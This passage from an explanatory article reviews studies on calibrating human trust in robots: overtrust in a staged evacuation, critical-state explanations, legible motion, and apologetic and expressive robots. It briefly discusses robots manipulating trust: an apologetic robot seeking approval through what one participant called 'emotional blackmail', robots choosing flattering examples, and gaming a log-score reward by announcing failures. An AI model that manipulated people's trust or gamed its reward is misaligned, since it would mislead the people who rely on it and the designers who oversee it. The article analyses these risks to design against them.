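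The researchers then tried to predict whose opinion deserved trust in each case. They used three contextual bandits, algorithms that choose an option based on the situation and learn from the resulting reward. The best scored about 7,858 points and cut the distance from 2,640 to 761, a large gain, but the worst scored only 4,380 points, fewer than the doctors had earned alone. No doctor saw the predictions, and the algorithms received the correct answer immediately after each case. A person sharing a table with a robot arm gets feedback that fast, but many users of other robots don't.

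### Following a robot that has just failed

People can have good evidence that a robot is unreliable and rely on it anyway. The best-known demonstration is the staged fire in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016). A robot first guided each participant to a meeting room. Its staged failures included entering the wrong room and circling there, according to the World Economic Forum's *Would you trust a robot to save your life?* (2016). Then an alarm went off, artificial smoke filled the corridor, and the robot pointed the way out.

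All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. In smaller follow-up studies, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in.

The groups were small. Even if one person in ten would refuse to follow a robot that had just failed, there would be a 25% chance that nobody in a group of 13 refused. Participants may also have suspected that the fire was staged and that the researchers would keep them safe. Still, the result is far from what calibrated trust would produce, since the robot's failures made no visible difference to whether people relied on it.

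The emergency seems to have affected people's trust. Computerworld's *People trusted this robot in an emergency, even when it led them astray* (2016) reports that in other experiments, without an emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes. They could evidently learn from a robot's failures, but with little time, smoke in the corridor and a robot that looked as if it was there to help, they may not have applied what they had learned.

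Communication can add to this tendency. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) used a simulated emergency in which a robot directed people one way while a crowd of animated characters went another. People were more likely to follow the robot if it explained itself. This would save lives if the robot was directing them to a better exit, but would lead to deaths if the crowd was right. An explanation improves calibration only if it persuades people more when the robot is right than when it is wrong.

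### Showing people where a robot might fail

Researchers have to test an explanation on robots of different quality to find out whether it makes trust match reliability, because a good explanation would increase reliance on an able robot and reduce reliance on a poor one. Wang, Pynadath and Hill (2016), in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, compared automatically generated explanations for robots of differing ability. They started from the theory that people trust a robot more accurately if they better understand how it makes decisions. They also note that handwritten explanations can maintain trust in a system that is not fully reliable. But maintaining trust in a robot that deserves less of it makes calibration worse.

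Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested a method meant to do that. A critical state is a situation in which the choice of action matters a great deal. To find such states, they compare the value of the robot's best action with the average value of all its actions:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t

Here Q(s, a) is the value of action a in state s, as in Q-learning, and t is a threshold the designer picks. If one of ten actions is worth 10 points and the others are worth nothing, the difference is 9 and the state is probably critical. If all ten are worth between 9 and 10 points, the difference is less than 1. A car behind a braking lorry is in a critical state, while a car on an empty road rarely is.

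Huang and colleagues trained two programs to steer a simulated car past slower traffic, one of them for less than a third as long as the other. The less trained program crashed only slightly more often, once every 640 time steps instead of once every 700, but it failed in some simple situations that the other could handle. Sixty people recruited online saw both programs in one of three ways. One group saw what each program did in ten of its critical states, another saw what each did in random states, and the third watched a minute of driving. Everyone then looked at a series of traffic situations and rated how likely they would be to take control.

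Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse program than from the better one (p = 0.001). They were also less likely to take control overall. Their trust ratings were higher for the better program, but not significantly, so a questionnaire alone would not have detected the effect. This is some of the best evidence that communication can improve calibration. However, the analysis combined all seven critical situations in the test, so it shows that people were warier of the worse program but not that they would have taken over in the situations it couldn't handle.

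In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 72 participants judged a program that played the video game Pong, most of them after seeing a few of its critical states. Trust fell sharply if one of these states showed the program making the wrong move, but ratings did not fall significantly if the set lacked a situation that should have been included, which meant that the program did not treat the situation as important. A robot that shows people the situations it treats as critical can't show them the ones it has missed, and people seem to find such gaps hard to spot.

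A robot that chose examples to raise trust would show the situations it handled best. Huang and colleagues' method avoids this by selecting the states where the action matters most, whether or not the program acts correctly in them.

### Clear motion and corrections

Legible motion might improve calibration more directly, by letting people see a mistake coming. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 60 people, who each supervised a robot arm as it placed 64 coloured shapes in holes of the same colour. Participants could push the arm towards the right hole at any time. Without correction, the competent robot would have placed 75% of the shapes correctly and the weak one 25%. Each robot moved legibly, efficiently or misleadingly, so there were six groups of ten people.

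Legibility had no significant effect on how accurately people judged when to correct the robot. With only ten people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but its other measurements suggest why there may have been none. People mostly waited until late in the motion to step in. With legible motion, the competent robot had 16% of its path left when they did, and the weak one had 4%. By then, almost any movement shows where the robot is going. Half of the failures also narrowly missed the correct hole, and a swing that shows which hole the robot is heading for doesn't reveal that it will miss.

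The robot's competence affected how often people missed its failures, but the direction is uncertain. According to the paper, people failed to correct 11% of the weak robot's failures and only 3% of the competent robot's, so they were laxer with the robot they had more reason to doubt. The paper's own counts do not fit this. The weak robot would have failed in 1,440 of its 1,920 placements without correction. If people had missed 11% of those failures and needlessly corrected 2% of the successes, as the paper reports, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the paper lists 1,411.

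The figures fit much better if the paper has swapped the labels of two measures. The 11% and 3% would then be the share of uncorrected placements that failed, which is bound to be higher for a robot that fails more. People would have missed about 4% of the weak robot's failures and 7% of the competent robot's. The researchers originally predicted this difference because they expected people to trust the competent robot more.

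On either reading, people were well calibrated. They left at least 90% of the good placements alone and allowed at most about 11% of the bad ones. Their only job was to watch a slow arm, which they could push aside at the last moment. People who had other work to do, or who faced a robot too fast to catch, would have to decide much earlier, and legible motion might then matter more.

### Apologies, gestures and lost trust

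Robots can also respond to their own failures. In *Believing in BERT* (2016), Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues had 21 people make an omelette with polystyrene eggs handed to them by BERT2, a humanoid robot at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. One was silent and made no mistakes. Another was silent and dropped an egg, then tried a different way of handing it over. The third also dropped an egg, but it asked whether people were ready, apologised with a sad face and said it would try something different.

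| Version | Trust, out of 5 | Chosen for the job |
|---|---|---|
| Silent, no mistakes | 2.57 | 6 people |
| Silent, dropped an egg | 2.00 | Nobody |
| Expressive, dropped an egg | 2.66 | 15 people |

People trusted the expressive robot significantly more than the silent one that made the same mistake, and about as much as the one that made none. Most chose it even though working with it took 50% longer. These results are ambiguous evidence about whether trust matched reliability. The two robots that made the mistake were equally likely to drop an egg, so if trust means expecting a safe handover, people trusted the expressive one more than its reliability justified. But it also gave people useful information by telling them when to hold out a hand and showing that it had detected its error, which might reasonably lead someone to expect fewer errors later. The experiment changed speech, facial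 expression and apology together, so it can't separate their effects.

It did show that people's judgments of a robot are unreliable when the robot itself asks for them. At the end, the expressive robot asked whether it had got the job. Some participants were reluctant to say no, and one said yes but chose the silent, faultless version on the questionnaire. Another wrote "emotional blackmail" on a notepad. A robot that learned from such answers would learn to look sad in order to get approval.

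A larger study suggests that expressiveness gives less protection when the robot's errors are rude. Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues published it in Science Robotics in 2026 as *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior in social human-robot interaction*. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper made eye contact, nodded and gestured for half of the men, and spoke the same lines without moving for the rest.

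The men chatted with Pepper and made decisions with it, such as which item would be most useful on a desert island. Pepper then argued for a different choice, and the researchers recorded how often the men changed their minds. In the first two rounds, Pepper's reasoning was sound. In the third, it interrupted, made irrelevant remarks and gave illogical reasons. Its influence over the men's choices fell by more than half, and their trust ratings dropped sharply for both versions.

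The expressive and motionless robots differed mainly in how people processed their errors. A forehead sensor showed more activity in brain regions people use to reason about what others are thinking, but only when the expressive robot made mistakes. The researchers interpret this as a response to a breach of social rules rather than to a technical fault. In the expressive group, a rise in oxytocin, a hormone better known for its role in bonding, correlated with lower trust, and lower trust correlated with less influence. These correlations are exploratory and don't establish causation.

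It is less certain that errors did more harm when the robot was expressive. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* reports that trust fell faster and further for the expressive robot. The researchers' own article, *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (2026), by Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, reports only that errors reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. Drexel University's account says that trust fell for both versions, but that the loss affected people's behavior only with the expressive one.

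If that is right, ratings are a better guide to reliance for an expressive robot than for a motionless one, and people responded sensibly to both, since a robot that argues illogically should lose influence. The study could not measure calibration more exactly because the tasks were partly matters of taste. For example, participants also ranked paintings, a task with no correct answer.

The participants were all young men, and the researchers used only one kind of robot. All participants encountered the errors only in the third and last round, so fatigue or boredom could explain some of the loss of influence.

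The two studies seem to disagree about whether an engaging manner protects a robot that fails. *Helping or watching it happen* (2026), a paper on robot failures in a turn-taking game, notes that earlier findings on how failures affect people's views of robots conflict. In these two studies, the type of failure may explain the difference. BERT2 dropped an egg and apologised, while Pepper made errors in manners and reasoning and never apologised. Ayaz and colleagues want to test next whether an apology would help.

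### Rewarding a robot for admitting its limits

None of these signals improves calibration unless it carries information about how likely the robot is to fail. A communication reward that favours calibrated trust therefore has to pay for accurate beliefs about the robot's success as well as its intention. Engineers can use the log score for this, applied to the probability that the person gave beforehand to whatever then happens. Suppose the arm lifts equal numbers of bottles and cups:

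| What the person believes | Average log score per lift (bits) |
|---|---|
| 95% success with everything | −1.03 |
| 50% success with everything | −1.00 |
| 77.5% success with everything | −0.77 |
| 95% with bottles, 60% with cups | −0.63 |

Someone who assumes the arm is as good with cups as with bottles scores slightly worse than someone who has no idea how good it is. Telling people the average success rate helps, and telling them the rate for each object helps more. Vague warnings, such as saying "I might drop this" with every reach, earn the robot little. A reward based on trust ratings would instead penalise the arm for mentioning the cups. Steering the ratings towards a target, as Guo and colleagues proposed, avoids that penalty, but in their model the robot can reduce excessive trust only by failing.

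The score also has a loophole, because an arm that announced it would drop every cup, and then did so, would get a perfect zero. Designers can close the loophole by using only the task reward to determine how the arm lifts things and applying the score only to what the arm communicates.

The robot also needs an accurate estimate of its own limits. An arm can record its lifts, but the record is no help with a vase it has never seen. A learned estimate of its chances could be overconfident, so engineers would have to check its stated confidence against results. The arm should also signal its doubt as it reaches for the cup, when people need the warning, because the staged fire suggests that people who have seen a robot fail may not remember this when an alarm is ringing.

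Accurate beliefs about the robot may not lead to better decisions. Henrique and Santos cite an experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy in which displaying an AI system's confidence in each case improved the calibration of trust but not performance. Knowing that a robot arm has low confidence in a task helps little if the person who takes over is just as likely to make a mistake. Henrique and Santos also cite work by Ma and colleagues, who found that people need a realistic view of their own abilities to rely on an AI system appropriately.

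For this reason, the reward should also include what the pair achieves, with a full penalty for any failure the person could have prevented. This repeats the outcome-only design, which works only if failures occur during training and testing. A robot arm that drops one cup in a thousand would give its designers almost no data on whether people step in at the right moment. They would have to stage failures, as Wang, Wang and colleagues did, and make them hard to tell from real ones. Otherwise the robot may learn to warn people only about the failures its designers thought of.
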